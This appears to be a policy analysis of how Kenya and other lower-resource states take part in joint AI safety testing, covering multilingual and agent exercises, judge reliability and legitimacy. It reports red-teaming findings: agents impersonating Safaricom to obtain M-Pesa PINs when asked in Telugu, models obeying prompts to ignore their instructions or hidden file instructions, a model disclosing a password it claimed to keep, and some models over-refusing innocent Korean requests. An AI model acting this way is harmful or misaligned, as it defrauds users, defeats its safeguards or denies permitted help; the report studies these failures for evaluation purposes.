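In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's staff checked the models' Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. They used Singapore's guide and worked on results that Singapore had produced. There is no record that they chose a model or repeated a test.

Kenya did considerably more in the agent exercise five months later. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. Apart from the leads, the only other member to supply new tasks was France, which took them from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark. Kenya's tasks made up about 6% of all the tasks in Singapore's strand and an eighth of those on fraud. Kenya also translated the dataset into Kiswahili, checked the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs. The reports on both exercises list four Kenyans as co-authors.

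Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. In Adan and colleagues' terms, Kenya gained content authority but no framework or infrastructure authority. Three other members that were not leads (Australia, France and South Korea) contributed substantially to the design and also ran models.

The price of computing can hardly explain the difference. Kenya would have needed 312 runs to test both models on all 156 tasks in Kiswahili. If each run used 20,000 tokens at $25 per million, the price assumed for the health ministries' test, the runs would have cost $156, and Moonshot is free. Keeping the tests working would have been harder, because agents often failed for technical reasons and a translation error could break a tool. Someone in Nairobi would have needed the skills and several weeks to deal with such problems.

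Team size does not explain it either. The EU's AI Office ran its cybersecurity tests with four credited authors, and Kenya also had four. Adan and colleagues had to estimate these numbers from the order of the names. A credited author might also have worked on an exercise for a day or for months.

### Canada's similar role

Canada has no recorded model run in any exercise, although it is a rich country. In the multilingual exercise, it worked on the Cantonese and Farsi prompts, checked the answers and wrote the analyses for both languages. In the agent exercise, it did the same for Farsi and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. It had nine credited authors in that exercise, more than France or South Korea, which both ran models.

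Poverty alone does not explain who ran the models, since Canada ran none and neither did Japan in July 2025. The organisers may have divided the work by language skills and available time, or by who volunteered. But Kenya and Canada could have ended up with the same role for different reasons. Canada may have chosen language work because it had other uses for its engineers, while Kenya may have had no engineer to spare. Canada's record therefore does not rule out that a lack of money affected Kenya's role.

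Canada has other ways to influence how the Network tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they can so that others can judge and, where feasible, repeat their work. It was one of three papers by members that AISI highlighted after the Network's July 2026 meeting. The other two came from Singapore and France, and none came from Kenya.

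### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also looked outside the Network for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories, found more than 200 candidates, assessed 47 closely and kept 12. To be included, a project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough documentation to cover at least two parts of the framework. Three researchers classified each project independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

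Eight of the twelve projects in the sample have a grade for independence. Two of these eight are the Network's multilingual and agent exercises, seen from Kenya's side. Two of the other four projects, a Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench and a review of research on AI in African universities, did not run any models. In the remaining two, one led from Barcelona and the other from Georgia Tech in the US, no African author had a role in the design or analysis, so there was no African evaluator to grade.

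Only two of the eight got the top grade. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech developers need to build speech recognition for Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing, but the foundation had no say in the design. The study used only about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $5 an hour.

SAfriSenti, a project of two South African universities, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages and tested how well models could recognise the feelings expressed in the tweets. The team used university computers and paid for some cloud services. Native-speaking volunteers helped label the tweets, which kept costs down but limited how much the team could do.

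AfroBench and IrokoBench were more ambitious in scope. AfroBench combines 22 datasets covering 64 languages. IrokoBench has three sets of tasks, translated by hand into 17 African languages. Africans led the design of both, but AfroBench relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, and IrokoBench depended on five short-term sources of support. Adan and colleagues grade both as partially independent, because the teams controlled what they tested and published but could not continue without this support. AfroBench's team also made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, that others can run more cheaply.

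The comparison is imperfect because Sunbird and SAfriSenti used models that their own teams had trained or adapted, so they did not need a developer's cooperation. A team comparing commercial chatbots has to work under the terms of the companies that sell them. An AI safety institute's work is more like AfroBench than like a study of speech recognition.

The classification is also inconsistent. Credits are supposed to count as partial infrastructure authority, and Lelapa AI, which used free credits from Microsoft, is classified that way. AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura, another African-language benchmark, also relied on credits, but Adan and colleagues treat their infrastructure as wholly external. The difference may be justified, because Lelapa ran its own model on the chips its credits covered, while Uhura's team used models through companies' online services and outside partners supplied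 AfroBench's infrastructure. If all three benchmarks counted as partial, their grade for independence would stay the same, but the number of projects in constrained independence would rise from three to six and the number in dependent innovation would fall from five to two.

### Short-term credits

Technology companies and cloud providers give researchers credits for model queries or rented chips. Adan and colleagues checked the published terms of the programmes behind the African projects as of December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic tied their credits to individual projects, and researchers had to apply again for more. OpenAI did not disclose how long access lasted and decided each new application at its own discretion. Google's credits expired at the end of each cycle. Amazon's programme, which none of the twelve projects used, ran in twelve-month cycles.

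None of the programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so teams had to spend time applying. IrokoBench's team had to apply to several funders.

Credits could also make researchers more cautious, because someone who expects to apply to the same company next year has a reason to be less critical of it, even if nobody at the company asks. None of the company programmes published rules on what researchers may publish. Adan and colleagues take this concern from earlier research on industry funding and do not document any case of a company withdrawing credits because of a finding. Credits are worth having for a team that would otherwise have no access, but they are a poor basis for a government institute that has to keep testing regardless of what its suppliers think of the results.

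Other kinds of funding come with different conditions. The Lacuna Fund, which gives grants for datasets and supported IrokoBench, requires open data and public results. The Hewlett Foundation can make multi-year grants and generally leaves academic researchers free to publish. These grants also end, but the company whose model is being tested does not decide whether to renew them.

### The AEF-1 standard

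Adan and colleagues compare the African projects with AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test or study AI, publishes the standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's eight founding members, including METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

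AEF-1 sets the minimum conditions on computing power, open-ended queries, time and freedom of method. Ideally, evaluators should also be able to examine a model's internals. AEF-1 has further provisions on conflicts of interest, transparent reporting and sensitive information.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write the standard, has explained how it applies these rules. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. If limited access prevents a proper assessment, it says so in its report. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot make it hide bad results.

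None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest but fell short because of money. Uhura had a different problem, which was that it depended on the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors, and the team tested OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's. The team disclosed these ties, so readers can take them into account, but it could not have run the tests if the companies had ended its access.

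Meeting the standard also depends on the developer's cooperation. SecureBio can ask for a model without its filters because developers already involve it in pre-release testing. A university team using research credits is unlikely to be given one. Adan and colleagues add that most of the organisations that drafted standards like AEF-1 already had the necessary infrastructure. A buyer or regulator that accepted only evaluations meeting every condition could end up excluding the African evaluators who know the local languages best.

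### What the records cannot settle

Adan and colleagues worked from public documents and spoke informally with some participants to check their reading, but did not use those conversations as evidence. The leads wrote much of the exercise reports and may have described their own work more fully than other people's. "None recorded" therefore means nobody wrote down a model run. Kenya's staff could have tried their ten tasks on a model in Nairobi before sending them to Singapore, and the report might not mention it.

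The documents also do not give the members' reasons for dividing the work as they did. Kenya may have asked to run models and been turned down, or it may have preferred to have its small staff write tasks that nobody else could. These possibilities call for different remedies. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, who should be able to say whether Kenya asked to run models. The latest published exercise is from July 2025, so the documents cannot show what Kenya's institute has learned to do since.

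Adan and colleagues concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition. Their finding from the cases, that design authority alone never raised independence above "partial", also follows from their definitions. They grade a team as partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A team with design authority but no infrastructure authority of its own fits that description by definition, so more cases could not have changed the result.

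The documents provide good evidence of how often these arrangements occur, however one defines independence. African teams led the design of eight of the twelve projects but fully controlled the infrastructure in only two. In the Network's exercises, members contributed tasks and languages much more often than they set the rules.

### Conditions for joint testing

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions that outsiders can check against an exercise's published record. The table shows how they apply these conditions to Kenya's role in the agent exercise.

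| Part of the framework | Condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | Each participant leads on at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including metrics and scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring |
| Infrastructure authority | Each participant has its own access to models and computing power | Not met: Singapore ran the tests, with no record of a Kenyan run |
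| Access | Participants have written, multi-year terms that cover duration and renewal | Not shown in public documents |
| Adequacy | Tasks reflect participants' own risks, and the organisers validate automated judges in each language | Partly met: the tasks covered regional risks, but the judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyans were co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the material |

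The condition on access would be the easiest to meet. Before the next exercise, the Network could publish terms stating who may use which models and data, and for how long. Kenya would then know whether it could build on the work after the exercise ended.

NAAIMES already recommends validating automated judges by checking their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If most of the sample is in English, though, reviewers could miss a judge that misreads Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues' condition avoids this by requiring a check in each language, but this would create more work for the members whose languages have the fewest trained reviewers.

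Sharing design authority could make results harder to compare. If nine members each wrote their own scoring rules, they might repeat the pilot's confusion on a larger scale. Kenya could instead decide what counts as a pass on its fraud tasks while every institute used the same software and log format. The other members would still have to accept Kenya's judgement on questions such as how much help with a mobile-money scam is too much.

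Kenya is freer to reuse material from the multilingual exercise than from the agent exercise. Singapore put the multilingual datasets and metrics on Moonshot for public use, and the two models are open-weight, so Kenya's institute or a university in Tanzania could repeat the Kiswahili test without asking anyone. Mabonga reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* that reproducibility was among the Network's guiding principles at its launch, and open data of this kind puts that principle into practice.

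There is also a precedent for letting Kenya run a model itself without reorganising the whole exercise. In February 2025, Australia and Japan each repeated one language's tests on their own systems while Singapore ran the full set. Kenya could do the same in Kiswahili. If its run failed or was late, the other members would still have Singapore's results, and the Kenyan team could use its logs to work out what had gone wrong.

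## Do tests miss risks when these states have little part in them?

The Network's own exercises show that tests can miss risks when few people involved know the language and the country. Automated judges passed harmful answers that native speakers rejected, and most of the questions came from English-language datasets that had little to do with local crimes. It is harder to say how much would change if lower-resource states had a larger role, because some rich countries' languages had the same problems, and the best model in a recent test was almost as safe in ten African languages as in English.

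### Results in ten languages

The multilingual exercise of February 2025 used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Across the languages, human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate.

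The choice of model could matter more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan ministry could learn little about one model from a test of the other. Both models were weakest against prompts that tried to make them ignore their instructions. On these, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean. English did not always score highest; on privacy, it was about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B.

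Kenya's reviewers also found problems that a count of harmful answers would miss. Some Kiswahili answers repeated the question, answered a different one or switched to English. In other cases, a model gave part of the harmful information before refusing.

These results are only indicative. Vij and colleagues based them on a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers, with one for Telugu.

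### How a faulty judge makes a model look safe

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), and was between 6.7% and 8.9% in Farsi, French and Korean. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often counted such answers as safe because of the warning. In one French test, a model said it could not reveal a password and then named it, and the judge recorded that the model had kept the secret.

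Suppose the health ministries collect 600 English and 600 Chichewa answers from a chatbot. Their automated judge never flags a safe answer as harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only half of those in Chichewa.

| | English | Chichewa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 60 (10%) | 90 (15%) |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 54 | 45 |
| Share of harmful answers the judge reports | 9% | 7.5% |
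| Answers the judge gets wrong | 6 (1%) | 45 (7.5%) |

The chatbot appears safer in Chichewa than in English, although it gives 50% more harmful answers in Chichewa. If the ministries had set a limit of 8% on harmful answers, the chatbot would have failed in English and passed in Chichewa. A Chichewa speaker who read 60 of the answers that the judge had passed would find about five harmful ones, enough to show that something was wrong.

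Japan's institute found a real case of this. Its reviewers rejected 81 of 400 Japanese answers from one model, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers, while the reviewers accepted about 80%.

For the other model, the reviewers rejected 30 answers and the judge rejected 11. The judge missed 19 of the 30 harmful answers, but because most answers were safe, it still disagreed with the reviewers about whether an answer was acceptable in fewer than 5% of cases. Kiswahili's absence from the list of six languages is therefore not very reassuring.

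The true disagreement may also have been larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked. In Kiswahili, the judge marked some safe answers as unsafe as well as some unsafe answers as safe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

Researchers still check most automated judges only in English, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Judges that work well in English can do worse in another language, even one with plenty of data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the US company Scale AI and South Korea's institute, compared panels of three judges with human experts. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses harm or raises false alarms. The panel that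 did best on English prompts scored 0.882 on them but 0.754 on prompts that translators had rewritten for Korea. Another panel, which included two Korean models, scored 0.855 on the Korean prompts.

### Agents are harder to judge

In the agent exercise of July 2025, the two agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had. Seah and colleagues report that one agent passed 33% to 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and the other 14% to 35%. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but only because of the first agent. The chatbot and agent exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop in pass rates does not measure exactly how much riskier agents are.

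The overall pass rates also mix safety with competence, because an agent failed an innocent task if it refused or could not use its tools. The two agents passed 51% and 20% of all tasks in Kiswahili, not far below their 57% and 24% in English. The gap was wider on the plainly malicious tasks, where they passed 33% and 13% in Kiswahili and about 49% and 33% in English. A government that saw only the overall rates would underestimate the difference in safety between the two languages.

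One of the two automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of the less accurate judge says the model supports only English.

The ranking of languages is uncertain, however. Australia's separate analysis of Mandarin Chinese gives disagreement rates of 34% to 65%, depending on the judge and the type of risk. These rates are well above the main results, apparently because Australia included runs that its reviewers could not classify as a pass or a fail. The judges were also stricter than people in Mandarin, but more lenient in most other languages. A strict judge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a ministry to reject a useful system.

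In five months, Kiswahili went from one of the languages with the least disagreement to one of those with the most. Agents' work is harder to score than a chatbot's answer because the judge has to follow a series of actions and decide whether an unfinished one counts as harmful. The organisers had also stopped showing the judges' verdicts on the reviewers' main worksheet. Either this or the switch from chatbots to agents could have increased the disagreement, and the results do not show which mattered more.

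Canada's institute, which reviewed Telugu and Farsi, suggested putting a separate safety filter in front of the agents. It tried a small model, Granite Guardian, which flagged as harmful 99% of the Telugu prompts on fraud and 96.5% of those on sensitive information. But in about 50 of the 79 sensitive-information tasks, the user's own request was innocent. If the filter was run on all 79, it must have flagged nearly every innocent request too, and would be of little use to ordinary Telugu speakers.

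### Models that seem safe because they fail

A model that does not understand a harmful request may give a useless answer, which a tester can mistake for a refusal. In Farsi, the agents seemed to resist harmful instructions hidden in files better than they did in English, but Canada's reviewers concluded that the agents often could not carry out the instructions. The reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so an earlier finding that an agent is safe could become wrong even if its safeguards stay the same.

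*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) finds the same problem in Yoruba. An older multilingual model, Aya 101, appeared much safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood very little Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe responses rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. A table showing only these rates would make Aya 101 look like the better choice for a Nigerian hospital.

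Telugu reviewers in the multilingual exercise had the same difficulty. They marked many answers as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, but doubted whether this was right. An irrelevant answer may be harmless when someone asks for help with a crime, but a patient who asks about a drug dose could act on it. The reviewers also noted that the models rarely replied that they did not understand Telugu, which would often have been the safest answer.

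Testers can reduce this problem by scoring comprehension separately from safety. Someone who knows the language then has to read the answers or at least check the scores.

### Newer models have smaller gaps, but not all of them

Both exercises used models that are now old. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 showed large differences between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no harmful intent.

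*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent test for African languages. The team used an AI model, Grok 3, to generate safe and unsafe prompts about situations in particular countries, and had native speakers check them. They tested ten models in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and isiZulu. An automated judge scored how well each model handled the risk and how good its language was. The table shows average scores out of 100 for five of the models.

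| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages was only 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna but 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller open-weight model. A ministry with little money, or one that wants to keep patients' data on its own computers, might well choose a small open-weight model. That ministry would need local testing more than one that pays for the best commercial model would.

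Results in one of the ten languages may be much worse than the averages suggest, and the ten do not include Chichewa. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured the best-scoring model because OpenAI made both. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the scores. They also found that many answers to harmful requests were unhelpful because they were too garbled or incomplete, not because the model refused.

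Other recent work also finds that good results in English are not enough to show that a model is safe. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A machine labelled these answers, and no native speakers checked the labels, so the exact rate is uncertain. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, concludes that English results do not predict how safe a model is in other languages.

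Developers tend to fix what existing tests measure. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports that a 2023 model gave unsafe responses to about 83% of a set of Swahili test prompts. In a 2026 re-test, newer commercial models had largely overcome this weakness. But on a more demanding kind of test in low-resource languages, they still gave harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time. So safeguards can remain weaker in some low-resource languages even after developers have fixed the best-known problems.

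### Bad translations and missing questions

A test can miss a risk because it was badly translated or because nobody wrote a question about it. A better translation can fix the first problem, but it will not add questions about crimes that the original English test leaves out.

The multilingual exercise included several bad translations. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", so the request sounded much less suspicious and the model responded differently. Other prompts asked for private information about invented Japanese schoolchildren. When the Telugu team translated one of these, a model turned the child's name into the name of a school and then refused to answer. The refusal was correct, but it is little evidence of how the model would protect a child in Hyderabad.

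Large datasets can have the same weakness. Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. In one, policy documents machine-translated into Hausa scored 66 for translation quality, below the dataset's minimum of 70, while those in Swahili scored 93. The creators used the same process for both languages, with one native speaker checking 20 samples in each, and released the Hausa documents anyway. Someone who saw only that the dataset covered ten African languages would not know that its Hausa documents fell below the minimum score.

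The audit also found that none of the datasets had material on self-harm or sexual content that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Such material need not come from a government, since local researchers have already produced good datasets on hate speech in both languages, mostly from Twitter posts. But a health ministry would want to know how a chatbot responds to a suicidal patient, which a hate speech test doesn't measure.

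#### Mobile-money fraud

Kenya's ten tasks in the agent exercise are the clearest example of questions that a local evaluator added. Some concerned M-Pesa, the mobile-money service of the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom. In one, the user asked the agent to pose as Safaricom's customer service and get a customer to give up their M-Pesa PIN. Another involved payment codes that customers dial on their phones. All the other tasks in Singapore's strand came from seven public benchmarks, and Seah and colleagues' examples from these include an application for a US Social Security number.

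The M-Pesa tasks revealed failures by both the agents and a judge. Both agents refused to impersonate Safaricom when asked in English but did so when asked in Telugu. In the task with payment codes, both agents complied in both languages. One judge marked this as a failure in English but passed it in Telugu. The exercise caught this error only because Kenya wrote the task and Canada found people who could read the Telugu results.

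Ten tasks are too few to show whether agents are generally worse at recognising mobile-money fraud than other kinds of fraud. The cases show only that the risk exists and that a standard set of benchmarks can leave it out.

Once Kenya had written the tasks, others could adapt them. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service. Tanzania could presumably do the same for its own services. The hard part is noticing that the test should include the risk, and people who use mobile money every day are more likely to notice this than people who have never used it.

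Local evaluators may not have to write every question. Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to generate the situations behind their prompts, including some about ethnic tension and access to healthcare. Three people from each country then checked whether the situations were plausible and true to local life. This method is quick and spares reviewers from inventing disturbing material. But reviewers who only check a list are less likely to notice what is missing from it, such as a scam too new to be in the AI model's training data.

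### Would wider participation make the tests better?

Neither exercise ran the same test with and without local evaluators, so the size of the benefit is unknown. There are also good reasons to think that a test can sometimes cover a lower-resource state's risks without that state taking part.

#### Hiring native speakers

India is not in the Network, but Singapore reviewed the agents' work in Hindi and Canada reviewed it in Telugu. Both institutes found native speakers, who discovered many of the errors described above. A rich institute could do the same for Chichewa, probably faster than Malawi could set up its own institute.

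Speaking the language is not always enough to judge a model's answers. Canada's Cantonese reviewers worked with prompts written for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested anything illegal. A Malawian nurse in London could check a chatbot's Chichewa but might not know which drugs clinics in Malawi have in stock.

Someone also has to decide to hire a Chichewa speaker. The Network chose its languages partly because its members had people who could read them. If no member has a reason to care about Chichewa, it may not occur to anyone to test it.

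#### The problem with Japanese

Japan has a well-funded institute and helped lead the multilingual exercise, but Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement between the judge and human reviewers. The rate for Kiswahili was less than a third as high. A shortage of money or digital text therefore cannot be the only reason judges fail.

Japan's reviewers could measure the judge's errors and correct the score, although the country's resources did not make the judge itself more accurate. A country without reviewers would have had only the uncorrected score. This is a good argument for having native speakers check the results in every language, including those of rich countries, but a weaker one for giving lower-resource states control of the whole test.

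Local data can also improve the tools. Azime and colleagues used their dataset to train a small model that recognises refusals in African languages. Its F1 score was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for an existing multilingual tool that does not cover African languages. Native speakers would still have to check such a tool as the models it scores change, but they would not have to read every answer.

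#### Local tests that find less risk

Lee and colleagues expected models to be less careful with harmful requests about Korea, because developers had trained them mostly on American examples. They assembled 1,235 tasks on subjects such as terrorism, dangerous materials and fraud, writing 496 themselves and taking the other 739 from an existing benchmark, FORTRESS. Native speakers translated the tasks and, where it made sense, replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones. On the tasks that did not depend on the country, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. When the prompts stayed in English but concerned Korea, all 14 models gave less harmful answers.

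Part of the effect may come from the prompts. Experts had refined them against mostly American models, and translation may have made them less effective. When Lee and colleagues used short, plain requests instead, commercial closed models were still less likely to comply in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but the five general-purpose open-weight models were 6 points more likely to comply. Some models were also too cautious in Korean, refusing up to about twice as many innocent requests as in English.

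*How I Aligned Your Model* also finds that adapting prompts to the local setting has mixed effects. It made Apertus-8B less safe in all eight languages the paper highlights, but made three other leading models safer in most of them. Local evaluators may therefore find that a risk is smaller than expected, which would let a government with few testers assign them to other work.

Korean is a poor guide to Chichewa, though. It has far more digital text, and South Korea has companies that build their own models.

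#### Dangers that do not depend on language

Many of the most dangerous capabilities depend little on the user's language or country. A model that can break into a company's network can do so wherever its operator lives. AISI can measure this ability without Kenya's help, and a Kenyan reviewer who knows Kiswahili but not cybersecurity would add little to the result.

Safeguards are different. A developer might rely on them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, and people anywhere can write to that model in any language it understands. If the safeguards are weak in Kiswahili, that is a problem for Britain as well as Kenya, so AISI has its own reasons to want Kenyan reviewers to look for such weaknesses.

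## Does limited participation make AI safety regimes less legitimate?

Suppose the UK's institute hired Chichewa speakers, tested the clinics' chatbot thoroughly and found it safe. Malawi's government might accept the results and still object that a British body had decided how much risk Malawian patients should bear. More accurate tests would not settle that dispute, because it is about who was entitled to decide.

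Limited participation is a weak objection to the Network when its members are acting as technical bodies that share methods. It is a stronger objection when they decide what counts as harm, or when others treat their conclusions as if the whole world had agreed to them. Little is known about whether exclusion makes governments less willing to accept test results.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to be followed. Others then have good reason to defer to it even when they would have decided differently. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right.

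Whether governments accept a body as legitimate is a separate question from whether they should. Governments might trust a careless institute because it is famous, or distrust a careful one because of who pays for it. Surveys and votes can show whether governments accept a body, but establishing whether they should accept it requires an argument.

Writers on AI governance often combine whether an institution is legitimate with whether people believe it is. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) defines a summit's legitimacy as its "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority". Recognition depends on what people believe, but a summit can be fair even if nobody recognises it as fair.

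The Network gives no orders, so following it means something modest, such as using its methods or treating its members' findings as good evidence.

### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who studied the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A body has input legitimacy if the people it affects can influence its decisions, and output legitimacy if its decisions solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether a body's procedures are open, competent and fair, and whether anyone can hold it to account.

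| | The Network | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Ten members, one of them African | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Open to every UN member state |
| Throughput | Publishes reports on its joint tests, but the lead institutes set most of the rules | Independent of governments, with few procedures laid down in advance | Meets for up to two days a year |
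| Output | Test results, methods and guidance | Summaries of existing research | Exchange of experience and a co-chairs' summary |

Because the EU is a member, the Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states. The other 158 have no seat.

How the Network works also depends on its members' institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the legitimacy of the UK's AISI "strained", because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. This is a reasonable concern about British accountability, although ministers answer to an elected Parliament. Establishing the AISI in law would not give Malawians any more say than they have now.

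The UN's scientific panel has a broader membership. Nearly half of its experts come from developing regions, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), which summarises a meeting of diplomats that Kenya, South Korea and the UK co-hosted. But the experts serve in a personal capacity, so Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair from the Philippines, does not speak for the Philippine government.

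The panel's procedures are less settled. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. He also doubts whether the panel can stay independent of the technology industry, since four of its 40 experts work mainly for large US technology companies.

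The Dialogue has the widest membership but very little time. If the first session had run for six hours a day and consisted only of speeches, each of the 163 delegations would have had less than five minutes to speak.

The UN bodies therefore do better on input and the Network on output.

### Arguments for wider participation

#### Those affected should have a say

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
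2. Decisions about how to test AI affect people in nearly every country.
3. Most countries have no say in these decisions.
4. Therefore, they should get one.

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI argued in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that equity requires more voices to play "meaningful roles" in governing a technology that affects everyone.

The second premise is plausible. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that developed countries raise other countries' costs when they lead in setting standards and building evaluation systems. For example, a company in Malawi that wanted to sell a chatbot abroad might have to pass tests that no Malawian helped design.

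The first premise is too broad. US interest rates affect Malawi, but few people think Malawi should vote on them. It is more reasonable to give people a larger say the more they stand to lose and the harder the risk is for them to avoid. On this view, patients who will use a chatbot in Chichewa have a strong claim to help decide which answers are unsafe, but a much weaker claim to help design the company network on which AISI tests cyberattacks.

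The argument also applies to institutions more powerful than the Network. Developers decide which models to release, and in 2026 the US government decided for a time who could use some of them. These decisions affected other countries more directly than any joint testing exercise. A government that wants a say has at least as much reason to demand it from Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government as from the Network.

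#### Consent requires a way to check

1. A state freely accepts a safety finding only if it can check the finding or has good reason to trust whoever produced it.
2. Many states cannot check findings about frontier models.
3. They have no good reason to trust tests in which they had no part.
4. Therefore, if they accept the findings, they do not do so freely.

The third premise is the weakest, because people can have good reasons to trust what they cannot check, as passengers do when they board an aircraft. A government could likewise trust an institute that publishes its methods, has often been right and gets the same results as a rival institute. The argument therefore supports open methods and a right to repeat tests at least as much as it supports more seats for lower-resource states.

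Adan and colleagues argue that evidence from evaluations is legitimate only if the evaluation frameworks are designed jointly, because otherwise outsiders decide what counts as harm in places they may not know. This is a good reason to involve local evaluators in defining harm. But their case studies do not test whether evidence lacks legitimacy without joint design, and they acknowledge that their own framework does not capture legitimacy.

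#### A small group cannot speak for the world

1. A body can speak for the world only if most countries had a fair chance to shape its conclusions.
2. Most countries had no such chance in the Network.
3. Therefore, the Network cannot speak for the world.

This argument is sound, but the Network can satisfy it by being clear about whom it represents, without admitting 158 more countries. AISI's account of the February 2026 agreement has "international consensus" in its title, although only ten jurisdictions took part. An official in a country that did not take part could easily mistake the agreement for the view of most governments.

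The problem grows if a larger forum relies on the Network's authority. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* warns that if the summits relied heavily on the Network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and be less willing to engage. The summits would then lose some legitimacy.

### The advisory body's count

*Governing AI for Humanity* also provides the best-known figures on exclusion. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South. The remaining 68 UN members were party to at least one.

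The first figure is less striking than it looks because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies, so no more than seven countries could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it counts only formal participation, and a country could sign a declaration without influencing its wording.

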